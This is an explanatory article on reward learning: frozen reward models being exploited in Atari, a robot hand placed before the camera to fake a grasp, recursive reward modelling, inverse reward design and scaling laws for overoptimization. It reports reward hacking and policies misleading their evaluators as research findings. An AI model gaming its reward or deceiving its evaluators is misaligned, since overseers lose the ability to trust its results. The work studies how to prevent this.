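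A reward model that has learned from a whole successful training run can still fail when it is reused to train a new policy. Ibarz and colleagues tested this on nine Atari games by freezing the reward model from their best run and training a new policy on it from scratch. The new policy did not do significantly better in any game than policies trained alongside a reward model that was still learning. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, because it found behaviour that raised the predicted reward while the game score collapsed. The full schedule included 6,800 comparisons, but they came from a different training run, and the new policy could reach situations that run had not covered.

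An evaluator that kept giving verdicts throughout training could mark such behaviour down as soon as it became common. Performance still dropped now and then, but Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only with frozen reward models. Evaluators therefore have to keep judging outputs as they change. Most verdicts in these experiments came from a program with access to the real score, so the results don't show how reliably people would spot each new form of exploitation.

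Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the same remedy on small language models. In each of four rounds, they collected verdicts on the latest policy's answers, trained a new reward model on them and trained a policy against that model. A much larger reward model stood in for the evaluator, and its scores counted as the true reward. Overoptimization tended to decrease from round to round, but some remained after the fourth, and the gains shrank after the third in most versions of the procedure. Training each reward model on verdicts from all rounds so far worked far better than using only the latest ones.

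### The robot hand in front of the camera

New judgments don't help if the evaluator can't see what happened. In an example from OpenAI, a robot was supposed to grasp an object, but the policy learned to hold the robot's hand in front of the object, which looked like a successful grasp on camera.

This was evaluator error, so more judgments based on the same camera view would only have confirmed the mistake. This didn't require intent to deceive, because training strengthens whatever behavior evaluators approve. Language models have since misled their evaluators too. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped people judge depth.

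### Assistants for the evaluator

White lines can help someone judge a grasp, but judging a large computer network or the effects of a new gene on an ecosystem requires more help. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) set out a research programme for extending the method to such tasks. The programme assumes that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks it is easier to judge a result than to produce it.

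They support the second assumption with an analogy from computer science. Finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once can take exponential time with known methods, but checking a proposed trip is quick. They concede that the assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, where judging an answer can be as hard as finding it, unless the user also asks for an explanation. The analogy is weaker for something like a novel, which has no definite test of success.

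Their main proposal is *recursive reward modelling*. People first train an assistant on a task they can judge unaided. The assistant then helps them judge the outputs of a more capable system, which can in turn help them judge the next one. For instance, reading every draft of a fantasy novel written by the system would take far too long. Assistants could summarize the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop, and the person would judge the novel from their reports. These jobs are each easier than writing the novel, and people can train the assistants through reward modelling too. Christiano had suggested something similar for approval-directed systems.

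The division of the work has to cover everything that matters. If no assistant checks whether the novel copies another book, the writing system may copy. Leike and colleagues suggest training one assistant to propose a division and another to point out what it omits. They leave open whether small mistakes by early assistants would lead to larger ones later or whether training could correct them as it proceeds. They also call exploitation of the reward model "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling".

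The evidence is still limited. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites a 2022 study in which people working with an AI model answered questions better than either did alone, but adds that in other studies the benefit depended heavily on the task. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) says it is too early to rank recursive reward modelling against other ways of helping evaluators supervise AI agents in practical use, such as having two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question.

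### Learned rewards for robots in 2026

Christiano and colleagues collected new comparisons for every task. Many robotic reward models now work across tasks. They take a written instruction and a video of a robot and estimate how well the robot has done. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (November 2026), Liang, Lin and colleagues compared 27 such evaluators, including general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, on 1,117 videos of real robots.

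The best models were fairly good at judging how an attempt ended. For three models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, the attempt with the highest final score was the most complete one in at least three quarters of cases, compared with fewer than half for random choice.

The models were much worse at judging an attempt moment by moment. When GPT-6.1 Sol received the frames in order, it detected 24% of the moments when the robot lost progress. When it compared two frames at a time, it detected 36%, but two thirds of the losses it reported had not happened. Some models judged progress largely by how late a frame came in the video, since a robot has usually achieved more by the end than at the start.

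Broken constraints were the hardest to notice. Unlike a dropped cup, which looks like a setback, a cup placed neatly on the wrong shelf looks like progress to anyone who hasn't checked the instruction. General-purpose models detected wrong placements barely more often than they reported setbacks in general, and no specialized model detected more than half. None of the 27 models could indicate that the camera had missed the decisive detail, so the trick with the robot hand might still work.

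One likely cause is a lack of failures to learn from. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) point out in *Position* that failed attempts are costly and sometimes dangerous to record, and that researchers often filter them out of their datasets. They tested three reward models against human verdicts on pairs of attempts. The models agreed with people in 72% to 77% of pairs when the robot had to pick up an object and put it down, but in only 52% to 62% when it had to use a tool. Guessing would give 50%. In one video, a robot had to lift a lid without hitting the bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models' scores kept rising. When the researchers gave one of the models videos of real failures as examples, it agreed with people more often.

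Training a policy on such a model can make these mistakes more common. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a frozen reward model called Robometer. Before training, the robots opened the correct drawer in 17.2% of attempts and failed by opening the wrong one in 14.1%. The table gives the changes after training, in percentage points.

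| Reward used in training | Correct drawer | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| The simulator's own record of success | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer, with edited video | +14.1 | +1.9 |

Before training, most failed attempts achieved very little and got low scores, but opening the wrong drawer scored almost as well as opening the right one. Training therefore replaced the low-scoring attempts with ones that opened either the right drawer or the wrong one. When Luo and colleagues ran the trained policies on a physical robot, 24.2% of attempts failed by opening the wrong drawer, compared with 8.3% before training.

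In the Atari experiments with frozen reward models, a collapsing score revealed the problem. Here the success rate rose, and the reward model also passed the usual accuracy test. Given one success and one failure, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, it did so only 54% of the time, but such failures were too rare at the start to lower the overall accuracy much.

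The edited video in the last row of the table was a repair that required no new verdicts. Luo and colleagues edited each recording to put every object that the instruction didn't mention back in its original position, so the robot earned no reward for moving the wrong drawer. Without such a repair, a reward model that can pick the best of several finished attempts may still be poor for training a policy. Liang and colleagues consider the strongest current models suitable for choosing between attempts and filtering data, but they don't consider any of them reliable enough to reward a policy moment by moment.

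## Inverse reward design: treating a stated reward as evidence about the intended one

A frozen reward model, like the one that rewarded robots for opening the wrong drawer, scores every new output, even one unlike anything an evaluator has judged. A hand-written reward has the same defect. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose a method of the same name (IRD), in which a system treats a written reward as evidence about what its designer wants and interprets it in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

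Inverse Reward Design uses the example of Alice, an engineer who programs a robot to travel to a target. She expects dirt paths and lawns, so she writes a reward that favours short routes and penalizes grass, and it works well on her training maps. Then the robot reaches a place with lava, which Alice never considered. Her reward includes no penalty for lava, so a robot that simply maximizes it may drive into the lava.

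### From the proxy back to the true reward

The reward for a path $\xi$ is a weighted sum, $w^\top \phi(\xi)$, where $\phi(\xi)$ lists the path's features, such as its length and the number of grass squares it crosses, and $w$ gives each feature a weight. The weights Alice writes, $\tilde w$, are the proxy reward, and the weights that express what she wants, $w^*$, are the true reward.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that Alice is more likely to write a proxy if it leads to good behaviour on the training maps, as measured by the true reward:

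$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big)$$

Here $\tilde M$ is the training environment, and $\tilde\phi$ contains the average features of the paths the robot takes there when it follows Alice's proxy. The number $\beta$ represents her skill. If it is 0, she picks a proxy at random, and the higher it is, the more reliably she picks a good one.

The robot knows the proxy and wants the true reward, so it applies Bayes' rule to find how probable each candidate $w$ is:

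$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi\big)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w), \qquad \tilde Z(w) = \int \exp\big(\beta\, w^\top \phi_{w'}\big)\,dw'$$

$P(w)$ is the candidate's probability before the robot sees the proxy, and the result is its *posterior* probability. The normalizing constant $\tilde Z(w)$ sums the same exponential over every proxy $w'$ that Alice could have written, where $\phi_{w'}$ contains the features of the behaviour that $w'$ produces. Without $\tilde Z(w)$, a candidate that gave every path an extra 100 points would seem to explain her choice extremely well, although it would explain any other choice equally well.

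Suppose Alice can write only two proxies. One penalizes grass, so the robot takes a detour that loses 2 points in extra steps. The other doesn't, so the robot cuts across the lawn. If crossing the lawn really loses 4 points, the detour is better by 2, and with $\beta = 1$ Alice writes the grass penalty with probability 88%. If grass is harmless, the detour is worse by 2, and she writes it with probability 12%. She did write it, so a robot that initially considered both possibilities equally likely is now 88% sure that grass matters.

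Adding a lava penalty of 6 to either candidate changes none of the numbers in the calculation, because no path on the training maps touches lava. If penalties of 0 and 6 were equally likely before the robot saw the proxy, they remain equally likely afterwards, even though the proxy gives lava a weight of 0.

This depends on the robot knowing which maps Alice used. Suppose it wrongly believes that one of them contained lava and that crossing it saved 4 points. The robot would then expect Alice to leave out the penalty with a probability of 98% if lava is harmless and 12% if it takes away 6 points. Seeing no penalty, it would be 89% sure that lava is harmless.

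### A proxy as a set of demonstrations

The normalizing constant takes a lot of computation, because the program has to calculate how the robot would behave under every possible proxy. One approximation uses a random sample of proxies plus the candidate itself.

Another comes from *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), which infers a reward from demonstrations. The version that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use assumes that an expert chooses a path with probability proportional to $\exp(w^\top \phi(\xi))$, so better paths are more likely but mistakes are possible. A candidate reward explains a demonstration well if it makes the expert's path much better than the alternatives. The normalizing constant therefore covers all possible paths instead of all possible proxies:

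$$\hat P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi\big)}{\Big(\int \exp\big(w^\top \phi(\xi)\big)\,d\xi\Big)^{\beta}}$$

To use this for IRD, the program computes how the robot behaves on the training maps under Alice's proxy, then runs IRL as if an expert had demonstrated that behaviour $\beta$ times. The program uses her weights only to produce the behaviour, which fits the idea that a written reward is reliable only where its designer could see its effects.

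### Average reward and worst-case reward

Suppose crossing lava on a new map saves 4 points compared with going around it, and the lava penalty is equally likely to be 0 or 6.

| Choice | Penalty of 0 | Penalty of 6 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the lava | +4 | −2 | +1 | −2 |
| Go round | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A robot that maximizes the average crosses the lava. It behaves exactly as if it knew the penalty was 3, so its uncertainty makes no difference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore add *risk-averse planning*. The robot draws a sample of candidate rewards from the posterior and chooses the path whose lowest score is highest:

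$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\ \min_{w \in \{w_i\}}\ w^\top \phi(\xi)$$

If the sample includes both penalties, this robot goes round.

The result also depends on what counts as zero. If scores are measured relative to crossing, crossing always scores 0, while going round scores −4 or +2. The worst case for going round is now −4, so the cautious robot crosses. Changing the zero point this way would not affect a robot that maximizes the average score.

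Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points, and the average behaviour on the training maps worked best. Paths with those familiar features score zero under every candidate reward, so the robot is cautious only about departures from them. They think this reference point worked because the test maps resembled the training maps, and they expect the best choice to vary. The method was also much more reliable when it took the worst case separately at each step, probably because no single sampled reward then had to include the worst value for every terrain.

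A planner can also balance the average against the bad cases. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) does this with *conditional value at risk*, the average result over a chosen worst fraction of the cases. In the lava example, crossing averages −2 over the worst half of the cases. A planner that gives the overall average a weight of $\lambda$ and the worst-half average a weight of $1 - \lambda$ scores crossing at $3\lambda - 2$, so it crosses only if $\lambda$ is above two thirds.

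### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested IRD in a simulated grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The researchers compared how often robots entered lava when they used IRD and risk-averse planning with how often they did so when they took the proxy literally.

In the simplest version, the robot could recognize lava but had no evidence about how much weight the reward should give it. This tests for *side effects*, harm that results when a reward leaves something out. The IRD robots entered lava less often than the robots that took the stated reward literally.

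Another version tested for *reward hacking*, in which a system earns reward in a way the designer didn't intend. The robot had two sensors, which always agreed during training. On the test maps, lava looked like grass to the first sensor and like the target to the second. A literal robot whose proxy relied on the second sensor could head for the lava. An IRD robot treats a reward that relies on the first sensor as equally likely, because both rewards would have produced the same behaviour in training. Risk-averse planning then leads it to a target that both sensors recognize.

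The hardest tests hid the terrain type from the robot. For each square, it received 50 numbers whose distribution depended on the terrain, none of which specifically indicated lava. In one condition, the researchers drew 1,000 samples of dirt, grass and target squares and labelled dirt +0.1, grass −0.2 and targets +1. They then fitted a linear regression to predict the label from the 50 numbers and used its prediction as the proxy reward.

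That regression is a small reward model. The score it gives lava is arbitrary because the examples included no lava squares. Many other sets of 50 weights would lead to the same behaviour on the training maps but give lava a different score. The IRD robots again avoided lava, and the pattern of results was much like that in the simpler tests.

This is the most direct evidence that IRD could help with learned rewards as well as written ones. But the model was very different from a chatbot's reward model. It had only 50 weights, and the researchers chose fixed numbers as its labels instead of using evaluators' judgments.

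In another condition, a program first classified each square as dirt, grass or target, and the proxy gave a fixed reward to each class. Every method did worse. The classifier could misclassify a lava square as the target, and IRD had to use a linear function of the original numbers to explain behaviour that was based on these classes.

### Where the method can fail

IRD can find the true reward only if the candidate rewards include it or something close to it. The Lavaland experiments used linear rewards, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot saw terrain as ordinary colour values, probably no linear function of those values would represent what Alice wants. The inference also requires solving planning problems, which takes a lot of computation in complex environments.

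Risk-averse planning also avoids unfamiliar things that are good. If the robot found a pot of gold, and gold had never appeared in training, some candidate rewards would penalize the gold, so the robot would stay away from it.

The most unfamiliar option is not always the most dangerous. *Learning from World Feedback* (2026) penalized plans when a model was uncertain about what would happen next, and collisions became more common. The uncertainty was highest in open areas with little data, not near the obstacles. It concerned how objects would move rather than the reward, but a cautious IRD planner could make a similar mistake if the familiar route were the dangerous one.

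The model of Alice is also simple, allowing for random mistakes but not for a consistent blind spot. If she repeatedly approved a route that damaged a flower bed because she couldn't see the flowers, the robot would conclude that the damage was acceptable, and a higher $\beta$ would make it more confident. Evaluator error causes the same problem in a reward model. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used simulated designers and left studies with people for later work.

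### Comparisons, approvals and written rewards in one formula

A written reward and a verdict look like different kinds of information, but the same mathematics can describe both. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) treat each as a choice from a set of options. Every option $c$ corresponds to some behaviour $\psi(c)$, and people are more likely to choose an option if its behaviour has a higher true reward $r$:

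$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\big)}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c'))\big)}$$

| What the person does | Set of options $C$ | Behaviour an option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two outputs | The two outputs | The output itself |
| Approves or rejects an output | Approve, reject | Approve: the output. Reject: what the person expected |
| Gives a demonstration | Every path the person could have shown | The path itself |
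| Writes a reward | Every proxy the person could have written | What the system does in training under that proxy |

For a comparison between A and B, the formula with $\beta = 1$ reduces to $\sigma(r(A) - r(B))$, the Bradley-Terry model. For a written reward, it gives the IRD formula if the behaviour's reward is averaged over the paths the system might take.

For an approval, it gives $\sigma(r(\text{output}) - r(\text{expected}))$. This matches the approve-or-reject formula for the magazine editor, with the quality the editor expected in place of the threshold. The comparison with expectations also helps explain why the virtual dog's trainers judged the same step differently, since the dog's earlier behaviour had led them to expect different things.

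Even switching a robot off fits the formula, because the person could have let it continue. The choice is evidence that stopping was better than what the robot was about to do. Jeon and colleagues combine several kinds of evidence by multiplying their probabilities, assuming each choice is independent of the others once the true reward is known. In their experiments, demonstrations were most informative at first and comparisons became more useful later. Language models are usually trained in a similar order, with demonstrations before comparisons.

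However, the system has to be right about the options. With a comparison it knows both outputs, but with a rejection it has to guess what the evaluator expected. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) found that some wrong assumptions about the options made the inferred reward worse, while others neither helped nor hurt on average.

### What this adds to learning from verdicts

Ordinary reward modelling selects one reward function that fits the verdicts and uses it everywhere. The IRD approach would keep every reward function that fits them. If an editor has judged only news articles, these functions will agree about news articles but may disagree about poems, and the disagreement shows that the verdicts contain little evidence about poems. The system can then give an output on which the functions disagree a low score or send it to the editor, instead of assigning an arbitrary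 score that the policy learns to exploit.

IRD doesn't reveal why the editor gave a verdict. If every rejected article was both long and badly argued, IRD would keep both explanations, much as the Lavaland robot considered both sensors, and a cautious policy would write short articles with good arguments. But when a good argument needs a long article, caution can't determine whether length or argument quality matters to the editor. Finding out requires a verdict on a long, well-argued article, or an explanation from the editor.

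### Asking the designer again

In the lava example, if the robot can ask Alice about lava before it chooses a route, it will cross and gain 4 points if the penalty is 0, or go round and gain 0 if the penalty is 6. Its average gain is 2 points, compared with 1 for always crossing and 0 for always going round. Asking is worthwhile on average if the robot loses less than 1 point by doing so.

In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) have the system choose such questions. Their example is a program that buys flights. Alice would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. In training, the best option is a nonstop daytime flight for $7, and she adjusts the reward until the program selects it. She forgets to penalize overnight flights because the program never wrongly chose one.

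Her final reward shows only that she likes the $7 flight best. To learn how she compares flights that aren't her favourite, the system offers her two other rewards, one that would select a $6 overnight flight and one that would select an $8 daytime flight. She chooses the second, which indicates that avoiding the overnight flight is worth more than $2 to her.

The system calculates which question would be most informative on average and asks Alice that one. She either chooses from a few complete rewards or sets one or two weights while the others stay fixed. In tests with simulated designers, as few as five small questions, even randomly chosen ones, led to better decisions in new environments than repeated use of ordinary IRD. But Mindermann and colleagues point out that the system cannot learn the weight of something absent from the training environment, such as lava, by asking about rewards.

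For that, the system has to show Alice a new environment. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) built a system that searches for environments where the current reward might fail and asks the designer to revise it. They tested it on a simplified driving task in which a car had to change lanes around other vehicles and obstacles. The car's behaviour in new situations improved faster than it did with other ways of choosing environments. The system can propose only situations its simulator can produce, so it would find the lava problem only if the simulator included lava.

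### Combining several proxies

Alice may also find it easier to write a separate reward for each map than one that works on all of them. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let designers do this and used the IRD formula to combine the separate rewards. Each reward counts as evidence only about behaviour on its own map, and the program multiplies the probabilities.

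They tested this with 30 people on a grid world and 60 people on a simulated robot arm. Writing a separate reward for each environment took 51.4% less time on average than writing a single reward for all of them. The resulting behaviour also had 69.8% less *regret*, the amount by which its true reward falls short of the best possible. The benefit was greatest when each environment contained some but not all of the relevant features. Participants saw the path they were supposed to produce, so the study didn't test whether people know what they want. The robot also planned with the average reward, which in the lava example would lead it to cross.

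Multiplying probabilities can go wrong when the sources conflict. If one reward strongly indicates that grass is harmful and another indicates just as strongly that it is harmless, at least one of them must rest on a mistaken assumption. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources*, by Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), proposes spreading the probability over a wider range of rewards in such cases. The method balanced caution and informativeness well in a small simulated environment.

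### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Researchers do not appear to have applied the full IRD method to a language model, but they have used two of its components: inferring a range of possible rewards and choosing cautiously among them.

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, used IRL to infer the rewards behind language models trained to avoid toxic text. A single inferred reward can give a false impression of certainty, so in *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2026) use the Bradley-Terry formula to estimate a probability distribution over rewards. A wide distribution means that many different rewards could explain the model's behaviour. The researchers then check how far the distribution can be trusted and whether the inferred reward is useful for training.

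The closest counterpart to worst-case planning uses several reward models and trains the policy on the lowest of their scores. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that this rule and the ordinary average are two extremes of one formula:

$$\tilde r = -\tau \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\tau}\big]$$

The smaller $\tau$ is, the more the result depends on the lowest scores. In the lava example, where crossing is worth +4 or −2, the formula gives about +0.6 for $\tau = 10$ and −1.3 for $\tau = 1$. The result approaches the average of +1 as $\tau$ grows and the worst case of −2 as $\tau$ approaches zero. Hahami and colleagues suggest setting $\tau$ equal to the strength of the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point, so that developers don't have to choose another number. They give a mathematical argument for this but no experiment.

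Reward models that learn from the same verdicts and generalize in the same way may still all give the same high score to a bad answer. Hahami and colleagues cite earlier research in which taking the lowest score worked worse than averaging when the models were too few or too similar. IRD in principle considers every reward that could explain the designer's choice, whereas a handful of trained models covers only the ones training happened to produce.

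Methods can also be cautious without a separate reward model. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) calculates the rewards implied by several policies and uses the lowest. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), which cites IRD, instead adjusts how a system selects among candidate answers, so that the system benefits from an imperfect proxy without relying on it too heavily.

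*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) measures how much information a proxy contains about the true reward. It proves that, under certain conditions, a very capable system that maximizes a fixed proxy for outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless the designer provides an impractically large amount of information. The result covers both written rewards and reward models trained on human choices. It may also apply to some forms of worst-case planning, because the lowest of several fixed scores is also a fixed score. A system that keeps asking its designer questions, as in Active Inverse Reward Design, does not have a fixed proxy in this sense, but it still depends on someone recognizing a bad outcome before it happens.

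## Summaries and chat answers: what happens when a policy is trained hard against predicted preferences

A policy trained against a fixed proxy can often improve for a while before the proxy fails. Research on language models has measured how far the improvement goes, beginning with a system that summarized Reddit posts.

### From Reddit posts to InstructGPT

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a language model to imitate the short summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. They then trained a reward model on evaluators' judgments of about 65,000 pairs of summaries, and used reinforcement learning to train the policy on the reward model's scores.

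In an earlier project, evaluators had liked summaries that the researchers thought were poor. This time the researchers trained the evaluators, answered their questions in a chat room, and had them write down what each summary seemed to mean before they read the post. Evaluators still agreed with one another on only 72% of summary pairs. The researchers agreed with one another on 73% of a sample, so much of the disagreement probably came from pairs that were hard to judge rather than from carelessness.

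In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the same procedure to requests of all kinds and called the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations and ranked four to nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts. Ranking four answers gives 6 comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so the total was between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons.

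| | Summaries (2020) | InstructGPT (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators agreed with one another | 72% | 73% |
| Reward model agreed with evaluators | 62% to 71%, depending on which policy wrote the summaries | 72%, or 70% for evaluators whose verdicts it had not learned from |
| Gain | People preferred the policy's summaries to the users' own 61% of the time, against 43% for an imitating model ten times as large | People preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, a model over 100 times as large |

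The reward models agreed with evaluators about as often as evaluators agreed with one another, but that doesn't make their predictions perfect. Suppose that for every pair of summaries, 83% of evaluators would choose the same one. Two evaluators would then agree 72% of the time, while a model that always predicted the majority's choice would match an individual evaluator 83% of the time.

Ouyang and colleagues write that they aligned the system with the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves, rather than with human values in general. Evaluators put helpfulness first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final tests.

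Both systems come from the GPT-3 generation of models, which is far behind the models of 2026, but researchers still use the procedure and still study how it fails.

### The KL penalty

Both projects charged the policy for moving away from its starting point. If $r$ is the reward model's score for an output $y$ to a prompt $x$, the policy receives

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

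Here $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\pi_0$ is the policy before reinforcement learning, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. If training has made a summary ten times as probable, the logarithm is 2.3. With $\beta = 0.05$, the value that Stiennon and colleagues used in their main runs, the penalty for that summary is 0.12 points.

The average of this logarithm over the policy's own outputs is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, or KL distance. It is zero if the policy hasn't changed. The smaller of the two main summarization policies ended at a distance of 18, so its penalty averaged 0.9 points.

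Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the charge. It discourages the policy from producing the same kind of output every time, and it keeps outputs similar to the ones the reward model has learned about. How tightly it does so depends on $\beta$. If training could maximize $R$ perfectly, the result would be

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

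where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. With $\beta = 1$, an extra point of reward makes an output 2.7 times as probable relative to the others. With $\beta = 0.05$, it makes it about 485 million times as probable. Real training stops well short of this, but a small penalty clearly leaves a lot of room for the policy to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

### Higher scores, worse summaries

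Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an earlier version of their reward model, with weaker and weaker penalties for moving away from the starting policy. People compared each policy's summaries with the ones Reddit users had written. As the policies moved further from the starting point, their ratings rose at first and then fell, even though the reward model kept predicting that people would like the summaries more.

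The most heavily trained policy's summary of a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a secretive girlfriend use much of the same odd vocabulary, and most end with a plea for help. The researchers note that the summaries still convey the rough gist.

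The problem was mainly that the reward model mispredicted evaluators' preferences, since evaluators disliked the summaries when they saw them. New judgments from evaluators could therefore have corrected it, as they did in the Atari experiments.

Hand-written measures fail in the same way. Summaries optimized for ROUGE, a standard formula that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary, peaked in quality sooner than those optimized for the reward models, and at a lower level.

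### A large model in the evaluator's place

Asking people to judge every stage of such a decline is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its score as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred, and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimized a policy against one of the smaller models and used the large one to score the policy's answers.

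They used reinforcement learning and a simpler method called *best-of-n selection*, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n selection changes which answers come out without changing the policy, and a larger $n$ means harder optimization.

The KL distance for best-of-n has a neat formula. Rank all the answers the policy might write from 0 for the worst score to 1 for the best, weighted by how often it writes them. A single random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale. The best of $n$ falls at position $u$ with density $n u^{n-1}$, so selection makes the top answers up to $n$ times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm of that ratio gives

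$$\text{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For $n = 148$ this is $5.00 - 0.99$, or about 4. Gao and colleagues take the square root of the KL distance, $d$, and find that the true score follows

$$\text{score} = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

where zero is the average score of the original policy. The number $a$ describes how fast the true score rises at first, and $b$ how fast the gain wears away. The curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to zero at $d = a/b$. Here it is with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, values chosen to keep the arithmetic simple:

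| $d$ | KL distance | Answers to choose from ($n$) | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 148 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0 |

Choosing from 22,000 answers is no better than choosing from six, and choosing from 24 million is no better than picking an answer at random. The proxy score keeps rising down the table, so a developer who tracks only that score will not notice that answer quality has peaked.

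The researchers chose this formula after looking at data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it predicted the results well when they then ran best-of-n up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so they withstood harder optimization. More verdicts helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

Reinforcement learning follows a different curve, $d\,(a - b \log d)$, with its own values of $a$ and $b$. The gain disappears at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak, rather than twice. Reinforcement learning also needs a much larger KL distance for the same improvement, so a distance that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other. The methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them at equal proxy scores, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

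At any given distance from the starting point, policies trained with and without the KL penalty had about the same true score. The penalty only made training settle earlier, much like stopping it by hand. That is useful if training would otherwise go past the peak in true score, but someone still has to know roughly where the peak is. Gao and colleagues warn that the penalty's effect may depend heavily on their training settings.

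### Why the true score falls

Ordinary noise can't explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus a random error, and the true score and the error are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer with a proxy score 2 points above average then has a true score 1 point above average, on average. Half the apparent gain is luck, but choosing answers with higher proxy scores still raises the true score on average.

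A fall requires the reward model to err in a particular direction on answers unlike those it learned from. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training examples, the model may give an absurdly long answer an excellent score. Gao and colleagues think such failures account for most of $b$.

Their curve also gives a rough estimate of how much fresh verdicts help. If each of $k$ rounds covers an equal share of the total distance $d$ and starts with the same $a$ and $b$, the final true score under reinforcement learning is $b\,d \log k$ higher than with a single round. Going from one round to two adds $0.69\,b\,d$, while going from three to four adds $0.29\,b\,d$. This fits the repeated rounds run by Wolf and colleagues, in which the gains shrank after the third.

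In one respect, the experiment makes the method look better than it should. The large model's judgments are correct by definition, so there is no evaluator error. The large and small models may also share mistakes because they have the same architecture.

### How many comparisons a given amount of optimization needs

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the number of verdicts. Four years later, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL distance of at most $K$, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

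$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

$M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ different answers. If answer quality follows a normal distribution, the best of $2M$ answers is at most about $\sqrt{2 \log 2M}$ standard deviations above the average, and no method can reliably use those comparisons to find a better one. This limit is 3.8 standard deviations for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by little more than a third.

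Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a true evaluator of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, using best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers. Across 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak true score, although a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest reward model. The pattern held, with a slightly looser fit, when the researchers added enough noise to reverse a third of the verdicts.

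The practical advice is to let the permitted KL distance grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Developers miss out on improvement if it grows more slowly and risk overoptimization if it grows faster. But the proof assumes that the qualities of different answers are independent, and nobody has yet tested the rule with human judgments or on a policy trained with reinforcement learning.

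### Why an accurate reward model can teach badly

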